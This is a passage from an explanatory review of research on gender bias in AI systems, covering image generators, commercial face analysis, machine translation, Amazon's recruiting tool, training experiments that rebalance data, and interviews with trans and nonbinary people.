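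Nudity or suggested nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for trans terms and 14% for two-spirit terms, significantly more often than for words like "woman" and "man". It also appeared in 8% of the pictures for prompts that said "cisgender". The team suggests that the "gender" in "cisgender" may have triggered this, so part of the sexualisation may come from vocabulary that is rare in ordinary captions.

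The pictures also contained stereotypes. Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer" and 12% of those for trans terms, and text or symbols appeared in 28% of those for nonbinary terms. The models often gave trans women features that people usually regard as masculine. They typically dressed two-spirit people in an imitation of traditional Indigenous clothing, and these pictures were the least realistic. Most pictures in the whole set contained no people of colour.

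Safety filters also caused omissions. Stable Diffusion replaced some pictures with a black square, most often for prompts containing "transgender", including one for a transgender man at a corporate event. It still produced graphic pornography in other cases. DALL-E 2 refused some requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog, but accepted the same request for a man or a woman. It also refused some requests containing "cisgender", which suggests that the filter reacted to the combination of words.

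These three models are obsolete, and the audits of newer generators cannot show whether the problems remain, because DeepFace has only two gender labels, the teams that labelled pictures by hand also used two, and Contreras's software recorded only whether the figure was a man. For "a person", one generator might produce 50 women and 50 men, while another produces 48 women, 48 men and four people whom viewers would not place in either group. If the classifier labels two of those four as women and two as men, both generators get the same perfect score. The counts also exclude blocked pictures.

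As with photographs, a third label would not solve this, because people cannot tell from appearance whether someone is nonbinary, and a generated figure has no gender of its own. Auditors can instead name the identity in the prompt, as Ungless and colleagues did, and record refusals, nudity and stereotypes alongside the results for "woman" and "man".

Another method is to compare a model's pictures for a neutral prompt with its pictures for prompts that name an identity. Balestri describes a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of light-skinned Western men and least resembled its pictures of nonbinary and non-Western people. This method can show whom a model treats as typical without requiring auditors to assign a gender to each figure, but it depends on the model's pictures of nonbinary people, which may themselves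 be stereotypes.

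## Audits of systems in use: face analysis, translation and hiring

Face analysis, translation and hiring software affects real people. Auditors test these products by submitting photographs or sentences and counting how often the results are wrong or favour one gender.

### Error rates by skin type and gender

Automatic gender recognition software assigns a gender to a person, usually from a photograph of the face. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold it to developers as part of their face-analysis services. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on standard tests, so *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how well the software worked for different groups.

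They built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 politicians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, and the study counted types IV to VI as darker. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service assigned to the wrong gender.

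| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so two of the services were not far from guessing on the faces of darker-skinned women. These women were 21% of the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors.

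Poor photographs could have caused some of the mistakes, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people with many skin tones. They found the same pattern, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on these portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

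Earlier benchmarks had few faces that could have revealed the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark made for gender classification, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. The make-up of a test set matters because the overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the test set × group's error rate)

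IBM's software had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the new benchmark. If its error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall rate would be only about 5.1% on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of groups.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Even the smallest of these drops would leave Microsoft's error rate at about 3%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

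The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, though they may already have planned updates. The companies also knew which portraits the auditors had used, and anyone could download them. A company could have tuned its software to that kind of picture, so the new scores do not show how much the software improved on ordinary snapshots. Both audits tested only whether software assigns the expected gender, which is a different task from recognising who someone is.

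### Trans and nonbinary people in commercial face analysis

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, used people's own descriptions of their gender to test how the software treats trans people, which the politicians' labels could not show. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, using only clear pictures of a single face. The table shows the percentage of these photographs that four services classified correctly.

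| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed ten services, eight of which classified gender. All eight used only two categories, so their accuracy on photographs of agender people (people who have no gender) could only be zero.

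The reason the services did so much worse on trans men than on trans women is less clear. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed a narrower range of men than of women. The threshold at which a service switches from one label to the other could also matter. Amazon's software made more mistakes on men than on women, which suggests that it was biased towards "female", and this would add to its errors on trans men. Clarifai's was biased towards "male", and its results for trans women and trans men were almost equal. Buolamwini and Gebru had already criticised companies for not letting customers adjust this threshold.

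The percentages do not apply to trans people in general, because some trans men post under #man, and those who choose #transman may look different on average. The captions do show what a mistake can mean to the person in the picture. One trans woman wrote in a caption that she had spent an hour getting ready, only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Three of the four services also misgendered her.

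A two-category output can also hide the software's uncertainty. Clarifai gave one young woman a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that kept only the higher-scoring label would record her as female, with no sign that the scores were nearly equal.

### Companies that withdrew gender labels

In 2019, The Root reported that Scheuerman had observed that companies that responded at all tended to remove gender classification rather than add nonbinary categories. Three of the five companies whose services the team had tested later did this. Google's service had no separate gender classifier but attached words such as "lady" to pictures. In February 2020, Google told developers that it would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" because appearance does not reveal gender. IBM said in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software.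 In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state.

Automatic gender recognition is still in use, although some of its best-known sellers have left the market. Hong and colleagues used Amazon's software, which still sorted faces into male and female, for their 2024 study of data filters. Some of the 2026 audits of image generators relied on DeepFace, which does the same.

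Removing the gender label prevents one kind of misgendering and satisfies people who argue that software should not infer gender from a face at all. Auditors still need to test whether the company's other face software works equally well for everyone, for example by having it match two pictures of the same person and comparing the results for each group.

### Translating a sentence that gives no gender

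The Turkish sentence "O bir hemşire" can mean "He is a nurse" or "She is a nurse", but an English translation normally has to use one pronoun or the other. In an example from Caliskan and colleagues that appears in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), Google Translate translated it as "She is a nurse". A single translation like this may well be correct, so auditors look for a pattern across many sentences.

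Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, carried out an early large-scale audit of Google Translate. In April 2018, they put 1,019 job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Swahili, and translated the sentences into English with it. On average, 58.9% of the translations used a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The team could not identify a pronoun in the rest.

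When Google Translate assigned a gender, it was therefore female about 17% of the time, while the average share of women in these jobs in the United States was 41%. Even in healthcare, where women held at least three-quarters of the jobs, male pronouns were twice as common as female ones. Female pronouns appeared in 34% of the translations from Hungarian but only 4% of those from Malay, so an audit of one language would not have shown how the product performed overall.

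Some translation mistakes are easier to judge because the original sentence makes the person's gender clear. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested four commercial systems on English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", in which "her" refers to the doctor. A Spanish translation should use the feminine word for "doctor". All four systems were prone to gender-biased errors in each of eight target languages.

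### Double translations and their limits

Google responded to the criticism by showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some ambiguous text. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* dates this feature to 2018 and notes that it covers only some language pairs. Letting the user choose is the only complete solution when the text doesn't indicate the person's gender.

Gkovedarou, Daems and De Bruyne (2025), in *Gender Bias in English-to-Greek Machine Translation*, tested Google Translate and DeepL on 160 English sentences with no stated gender, such as "The assistant finished the work". Google's translation was masculine in 74.4% of cases and feminine in 8.1%, and most of the others contained errors. DeepL's was masculine in 70.6% and feminine in 13.1%. Google did not offer gender alternatives for Greek sentences, and DeepL did so inconsistently, for only 12.5% of the sentences.

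Google Translate also had trouble when the English sentence did state a gender. In 20 sentences, a worker in a male-dominated job finished "her" work. DeepL used feminine forms in all 20, but Google did so in only nine. Google translated one female construction worker as "the building". When the English sentence said a guard finished "their" work, Google wrote that a male guard had finished the work of several people.

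The team also gave GPT-4o detailed instructions and worked examples. For the ambiguous sentences without a pronoun, it produced correct masculine, feminine and neutral versions at least 80% of the time. With this guidance, a language model can handle the ambiguity, but it may not do so when someone simply asks for a translation.

### Ambiguous jobs in French, Greek and Spanish

Short, artificial sentences could exaggerate the problem, because real texts provide more context. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) used 9,805 English texts, including short stories, news reports and conversations. A language model wrote the texts to cover all 436 occupations in an international classification, and experts removed any that revealed the worker's gender. Six systems then translated the texts into French and Greek.

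The team measured bias with a ratio:

G = (p − r) / r

where *p* is the share of gendered translations that are masculine and *r* is the share that the chosen reference point predicts. If the reference point is equal shares, *r* is 0.5. Google Translate scored 0.92 in French and 0.97 in Greek, which means that 96% and 98.5% of its gendered translations were masculine. The least skewed system, a version of Meta's open NLLB model, still used masculine forms about 80% of the time.

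Context made little difference. For an average of 293 of the 436 occupations, the systems used the same gender in every text. Most systems translated secretaries into French as men more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women.

French and Greek speakers traditionally use masculine forms for people whose gender they don't know, and a defender of these systems could argue that software should follow ordinary usage. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues agree that the habit is common and has probably shaped the training data. But systems that only followed this convention would use masculine forms for every kind of job. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows the percentage of masculine translations for jobs with different stereotypes.

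| Stereotype of the job | Google, French | Google, Greek | Claude 3.5, French | Claude 3.5, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 98.0 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| Neutral | 97.5 | 99.5 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Feminine | 54.5 | 73.0 | 38.5 | 48.0 |

Jobs stereotyped as neutral were treated almost the same as those stereotyped as masculine, which fits the convention. The convention doesn't explain the drop for jobs stereotyped as feminine, so stereotypes must also play a part. The stereotype ratings date from 1975 and may be wrong for some jobs today, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

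More recent translation systems also favour masculine forms. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Every system favoured the masculine in Spanish, as did every system tested in French. GPT-5's Spanish translations matched the gender balance of the Basque workforce most closely, but the correlation was only 0.49.

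This study used the same ratio with workforce statistics as the reference point. The scores are easy to misread because a job with very few men can score higher than one with a larger share of masculine translations. In Spanish, housekeepers had the highest average score, 23.4, and receptionists had 7.7. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so a score of 23.4 means that about 85% of the translations were masculine. Men are 10.7% of receptionists, so a score of 7.7 means that about 93% were masculine.

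Pronouns in English translations also remain skewed toward men. *Translate With Care* (2025) included sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either a man or a woman, with only stereotypes to suggest which. Google Translate chose "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. For leadership and traditionally masculine subjects, it chose the man five to six times as often as the woman. Double translations have therefore not removed the problem. Prates and colleagues used different sentences, so comparing the two results cannot show whether Google Translate has improved since 2018.

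### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Hiring software is harder to audit because outsiders usually cannot submit test applications to an employer's private system. The best-known case became public only because people with inside knowledge spoke to Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters. He reported in October 2018 that Amazon had spent several years building a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating women and men equally for software and other technical jobs.

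The team had trained its models on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. According to Reuters, the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon changed the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways, and Amazon could not rule this out. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

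The usual explanation for the case, that most of the résumés came from men, may be incomplete. Suppose a model is trained to predict which applicants a company hired, and 100 of 1,000 past résumés contain the word "women's". If the company hired 10% of those 100 applicants and 10% of the other 900, the word does not help predict who was hired, so the model would not learn to penalise it. If the company hired only 5% of the 100, the model would learn to penalise the word. A model that instead scored each résumé by how closely it resembled the typical one would penalise "women's" simply because the word is rare, even if the company had always treated women fairly.

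The Reuters report does not show which of these happened, because it does not explain exactly what counted as a good résumé in training. It also gives no figure for how many stars a woman lost. Reuters relied on five unnamed people, and Amazon published neither the models nor the data. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

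The case is also a poor guide to current hiring software. Most of the recent experiments with language models that score résumés found a slight preference for women, but they used invented applicants and general-purpose models, so they do not show how an employer's own system ranks real applicants.

### Causes and updates

Audits of face analysis and translation usually include measurements, which the Amazon report lacks, but unlike that report they seldom offer a cause. They can show that a product on sale failed a particular group at a particular time, which is enough for a customer to demand a correction, but it is harder to tell what needs correcting. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that image quality could not fully explain the errors on darker-skinned women, but they could not tell whether the cause was skin tone itself or facial features and styles of dress that were rare in the training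 data, which none of the three companies had disclosed.

A company can also change its product at any time after an audit. Prates and colleagues warned in 2018 that others might not be able to reproduce their results for this reason, and Gkovedarou and colleagues gave the same warning in 2025. Neither an old error rate nor a company's announcement of a fix shows how the current product performs. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to publish the make-up of their training and test data, along with error rates for each group. If companies did this for every new version, outsiders could check the figures without discovering each failure themselves.

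## Experiments that change the training

The gender skews in Dolma and LAION-400M correlate with skews in model output, but a correlation cannot show that the data caused the bias. To test for a cause, researchers can train the same kind of model several times, changing one thing about the data or the method between runs, and compare the results.

### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia, in chest X-rays. Their main dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 images, 56.5% of them of men. The team made training sets in which women accounted for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. All the sets were the same size, and the images of women and men included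 equal numbers of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and measured accuracy separately for women and men:

AUC = P(score of an image with the disease > score of an image without it)

A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Models trained only on men were consistently less accurate for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When women made up 25% of the training images, average accuracy for women was still significantly lower than with an even mix. Training on an even mix worked about as well for each group as training on that group alone. The same tendency appeared in a second dataset, CheXpert, and with two other types of neural network. This is direct evidence that leaving women out of training data can make a diagnostic model less accurate for them.

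Later work shows that training on equal numbers of women and men does not always close the gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) used one image per patient, because some NIH patients had as many as 184 and a few people could dominate the results. They trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women. The mix affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases. But for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models tested on NIH images were more accurate for men even when trained only on women. On CheXpert images, models were more accurate for women.

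One theory was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, which slightly reduced accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. An anatomical cause should also produce the same gap in both datasets, but pneumothorax models showed large gaps only when tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they were trained on. Part of the problem may therefore lie in the test images or their labels. The labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by software, which can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". The team found signs of many such errors but could not identify what caused the gap.

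Training on equal numbers of women and men also does not help much if nearly all the sick patients are men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* varied the sex distribution of an arterial disease in the training data, from equally common in both sexes to present only in men. When the disease is more common in men, a model can reduce its training errors by recognising male bodies instead of the disease, and the study found that such shortcuts led to sex bias. The test group had only 40 members, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

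### Photo collections with equal numbers of women and men

Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* describes a 2019 experiment with software that labels people in photographs as women or men. The researchers gathered seven collections of photographs that differed in image quality and in the ages, races and nationalities of the people shown. They made one training set from each collection and an eighth from a mixture of all seven. All eight sets were the same size, and each was half women. The project involved more than 2,000 models.

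The model trained on the mixture correctly labelled 87% of new photographs, compared with 74% to 82% for those trained on a single collection. The test photographs came from the same seven collections, so only the mixed model had been trained on every kind of picture in the test. The result is therefore better evidence for training a model on pictures like those it will have to label than for diversity in general.

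Despite the equal numbers, six of the eight models were more accurate for men, and the other two were substantially more accurate for women. Pew warns that a model with 76% accuracy overall could be right about 93% of men but only 60% of women. The researchers could not explain why particular models were more accurate for one gender. All eight models started from a model that had already learned to recognise common objects, so some of the imbalance could come from that earlier training.

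### How balanced pictures still reveal gender

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested a stricter kind of balance on imSitu, the photographs of activities from the cooking example, and on COCO, a set of photographs labeled with the objects in them. They removed pictures until each activity or object appeared equally often with women and men, or nearly so in COCO. Then they trained models to name the activity or objects, but not anyone's gender.

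To detect bias in models that never mention gender, the team trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the output. If it can tell from "plate" and "fork" that the picture probably shows a woman, the output leaks gender. Correct labels can leak gender too, and mistakes change how much, so the comparison uses correct labels with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy:

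Δ = λ(model output) − λ(labels with random errors)

Here λ is the percentage of pictures for which the guess is right. Random guessing would give 50%, and a positive Δ counts as amplification.

| Training data | Correct labels | Labels with random errors | Model output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
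| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but did not reduce amplification. In COCO, however, it lowered the leakage from the model's output by about seven points. The measure may overstate amplification because the second classifier received graded scores from the model but only yes-or-no values for the labels, and graded scores can carry more information.

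Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of women and men cooking, but with children in many of the kitchens. A model can then learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so its makers could not balance everything else that differs between pictures of women and men.

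Blacking out people's faces in COCO lowered the second classifier's success rate only from 70.5% to 69.5%, which suggests that many other cues remained. Blacking out the whole rectangle around each person lowered it to 64%, but also hid many of the objects the model was supposed to name.

A better approach was adversarial training. A part of the system called a critic tries to guess gender from the model's internal numbers, and training penalises the model when the critic succeeds:

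model's loss = error on the task − λ × critic's error

In this formula, λ sets the weight given to hiding gender. Amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57 points in COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 in imSitu, while F1 dropped by about one point in COCO and two in imSitu. Combining the method with balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.51 and 4.64 points, but accuracy was much lower because the balanced datasets were smaller. The leakage figures behind these scores are lower limits, since a better classifier might find gender information that this one missed.

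### Adding gender-swapped sentences

Researchers can balance text data without discarding any of it. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies sentences and swaps the gendered words in the copies. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), the program adds *The man cleaned the kitchen* to data that contains *The woman cleaned the kitchen*. Training on both sentences doesn't teach a model to associate kitchens with women more than with men.

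*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which independently arrived at a similar remedy, shows why such systems needed it. In their usual training text, over 80% of the people and characters referred to with gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of males were more than twice as likely to include a job title.

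Lu and colleagues measured how strongly a system connects an occupation with "he" and with "she" in otherwise identical sentences:

bias = mean over occupations of | mean (score with "he" − score with "she") |

Adding swapped copies reduced this score by 66% in one system and 68% in another, with almost no change in accuracy. In a small language model, a careful version of the swap reduced bias by 46% and a cruder one by 85%, but the cruder one had an advantage because the test used the same word swaps as the training. When the models were trained on the original text, bias grew as they became more accurate. Adding the swapped sentences limited this growth.

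The swaps can go wrong. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth makes it false. Lu and colleagues' careful version used grammar to choose the right pronoun and left words referring to a named person unchanged. But their word list paired "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", which are not equivalent jobs. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained a model to write the swapped sentences because fixed lists miss words and can produce bad grammar. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives "he has hot flashes because of menopause" as an example of a nonsensical swap, though the sentence could be true of a trans man.

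Adding sentences makes the dataset larger, which could affect bias by itself. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this with small language models trained on about 100 million words, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences made the text about 59% longer and clearly reduced bias on two tests of stereotypes. Repeating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the swaps.

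They used the same approach to test filtering. Deleting sentences that a classifier rated toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect. This supports the case for removing abusive text, but they did not measure whether the filter also removed women or minorities from the data. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the model introduced biases of its own.

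Swapping "he" and "she" does nothing for people who use neither. Suppose a text contains 800 sentences with "he", 200 with "she" and one with "xe". If the program adds a swapped copy of each sentence that contains "he" or "she", the new text has 1,000 of each but still only one with "xe", so the share of sentences with "xe" has halved. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) notes that most work of this kind covers only masculine and feminine words. It instead added sentences with singular "they" to the training data for grammar-correction software. Ovalle and colleagues' experiment with "xe" in biographies showed that such additions can work for neopronouns too.

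### Changing pronouns partway through pretraining

Pretraining a large model from scratch twice is expensive, so some researchers go back to a saved copy and repeat only part of the process. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the last 7% of pretraining for models of four sizes from the open family of that name, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Stereotyped answers became less common at every size. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the bias reversed on WinoBias, the test that pairs pronouns with occupations. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers would not want to make such a drastic change in practice, though, because it removes masculine pronouns from the training text.

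Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a much smaller change to OLMo 2's training. They found occupations for which a partly trained model did better with the stereotyped pronoun. In the next stretch of training text, they changed the pronouns in documents that mentioned those occupations, using "she" for jobs stereotyped as male and "he" for those stereotyped as female. This altered 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. They then trained the model on the changed text and, for comparison, on the original.

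Bias fell in models with one billion and seven billion parameters, for both male and female jobs. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times, because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. This is strong evidence that pronouns near occupations help cause the bias, since the versions differed in almost nothing else. But some bias remained, and they do not claim to have found its only cause. They tested a small number of sentences, as few as 18 in one condition. They also tested the models early in pretraining, so the results do not show how much of the effect would survive the rest of training.

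### Four stages of Olmo 3

Post-training is harder to study this way because it changes many things at once. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through four checkpoints, or saved copies: the base model, then the model after fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), after training on preference pairs (DPO), and after training with rewards for checkable answers (RLVR).

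The researchers asked each model for stories about a worker in one of 15 occupations, with or without a university education. Half the prompts stated the worker's gender and half left it to the model. Repeated requests at four temperature settings produced 19,200 stories, 9,600 of each kind. Another language model then labelled the gender of each main character. In a check on stories with a stated gender, its labels were right 90.5% of the time.

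Each later checkpoint was more likely than the base model to choose a female character. The table gives the odds of a female character relative to the base model, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns convert these odds into the share of female characters for two invented jobs.

| Checkpoint | Odds compared with base | If the base share is 50% | If the base share is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
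| SFT | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 70% | 11% |
| DPO | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 73% | 13% |
| RLVR | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 76% | 14% |

The increase over the base model is clear, but the intervals for the three later checkpoints overlap too much to be sure that it rose from one to the next. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models chose women more often than their share of the US workforce in those jobs. The base model already did this for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the team chose its 15.

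Stereotypes about jobs persisted through post-training. Across all four checkpoints, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The statistical model multiplies the odds by the same factor for every job, so these ratios cannot show whether post-training weakened some stereotypes more than others. In the separate results for each checkpoint, however, male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters. The increase in female characters may also be limited to certain kinds of story, since an Olmo 3 model made almost none of its animals female in Finkley and colleagues' experiment.

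When the prompt stated the gender, post-training changed stories about women and men differently, in ways that a count of female characters would not show. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than those about men, but after each stage of post-training they varied less, by about half a standard deviation. Stories about both genders became less positive, but the drop was smaller for women.

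Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause of the shift in the text used for fine-tuning, about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male words by only 7.7% (2,412,130 to 2,239,724), while the odds of a female character more than doubled. Most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men, so a model that simply copied these associations should have written about more men. They conclude that neither count explains the shift, though they did not examine the preference pairs used in the next stage.

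The study does not isolate one cause of the changes it observes in the model. Fine-tuning introduces new text, a new format and more training together, so the results cannot show which of these mattered. The prompts also changed. The base model had to continue a passage that began "I am thinking of someone", while the later checkpoints were instructed to write a story. Some of the jump after the base model could therefore come from the wording, a weakness shared with Thaler and colleagues' study of an earlier OLMo. The three later checkpoints shared a prompt, but the differences between them are uncertain.

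A controlled experiment would fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same answers, but with the workers' genders swapped for one copy, and then give both copies the same prompts. If the swap had little effect on the gender of the characters in their responses, the cause would have to be something other than how often each occupation appears with women or men.

### Is biased data enough to explain biased output?

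The experiments with X-rays and pronouns show that changing the data can change the bias. The claim that biased data alone explains biased output is harder to defend, but some of the evidence against it concerns only simple counts. The children in Wang and colleagues' kitchen pictures are part of the data even though nobody labelled them, so balancing the counts can fail to remove a bias that still comes from the training pictures.

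*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same data in two different ways. Encoders learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, while decoders learned to predict the next word. Both favoured male pronouns, but the encoders chose neutral ones much more often. The training data cannot explain this difference, although the test could have contributed, since encoders filled in a missing pronoun while decoders compared whole sentences.

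Models can also learn a general preference instead of copying the pattern for each word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate English speech. In 221 of the 243 cases where one of them chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was the more common one for the word in the training data. But none of the systems closely followed the data word by word, and the study attributes part of their behaviour to a broader masculine preference. That preference may still come from the training data, where masculine forms are more common overall.

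Further training on a language without grammatical gender does not necessarily reduce gender bias. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version further trained on Basque. The researchers expected Latxa to recommend jobs more evenly to women and men, but its recommendations were more skewed, in one setting by up to four times. The Basque text may have had little effect on the answers, because Latxa was first trained mainly on English and the researchers prompted it in English.

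## Surveys and experiments with people

Researchers interview and survey people to learn how these systems affect those who use them or are described by them. They also test whether skewed images change what people believe.

### Trans people on automatic gender recognition

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 trans people by phone about automatic gender recognition. Three of them worked in technology. The researchers asked about possible uses in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

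All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for users. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven pointed out that you can correct a person. Others said a computer's classification would hurt more because it seems objective. One woman who would mind it less said she would think the machine was stupid and blame its designers.

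Several participants said that more gender categories would not help, because software cannot detect a person's gender. One feared that states would install detectors at the doors of public toilets, and another that governments would use the software to track trans people. Higher accuracy would not resolve these objections, because they are about being classified without consent. Participants suggested that a machine should ask for someone's pronouns, or avoid pronouns and use the person's name.

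The interviews explain why misgendering by software could matter, but 7 out of 13 participants is not an estimate of how common a view is among trans people. The participants were also responding to imagined situations. Hamidi and colleagues cite research linking misgendering by other people to feelings of stigma and exclusion, but they did not test whether misgendering by software has the same effect.

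### Harms that a pronoun test would miss

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI. The respondents tried demonstrations of software that finds names in text, works out whom a pronoun refers to, or translates. The researchers asked whether each kind of software could harm nonbinary people, without suggesting how. For each kind, more than 84% could think of a harm, and the respondents considered the harms from translation the most severe.

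Their examples went beyond wrong pronouns. A résumé scanner could reject someone because it does not recognise their chosen name as a name. Grading software could mark neopronouns as bad grammar. If a translated medical document used masculine terms for a nonbinary person who could be pregnant, a doctor might prescribe a drug without asking about pregnancy. A benchmark could detect the translation error but not its effect on the patient's care.

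Most of these are predictions, and the survey did not measure how often such things happen. All but two respondents were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to test their questions before surveying a wider group.

For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues asked ChatGPT for stories about a man, a woman, a nonbinary person or a person of unspecified gender who was, for example, buying a car or applying for jobs. They then showed some of them to nine nonbinary or trans people, eight cisgender women and eight cisgender men, and interviewed them about the stories.

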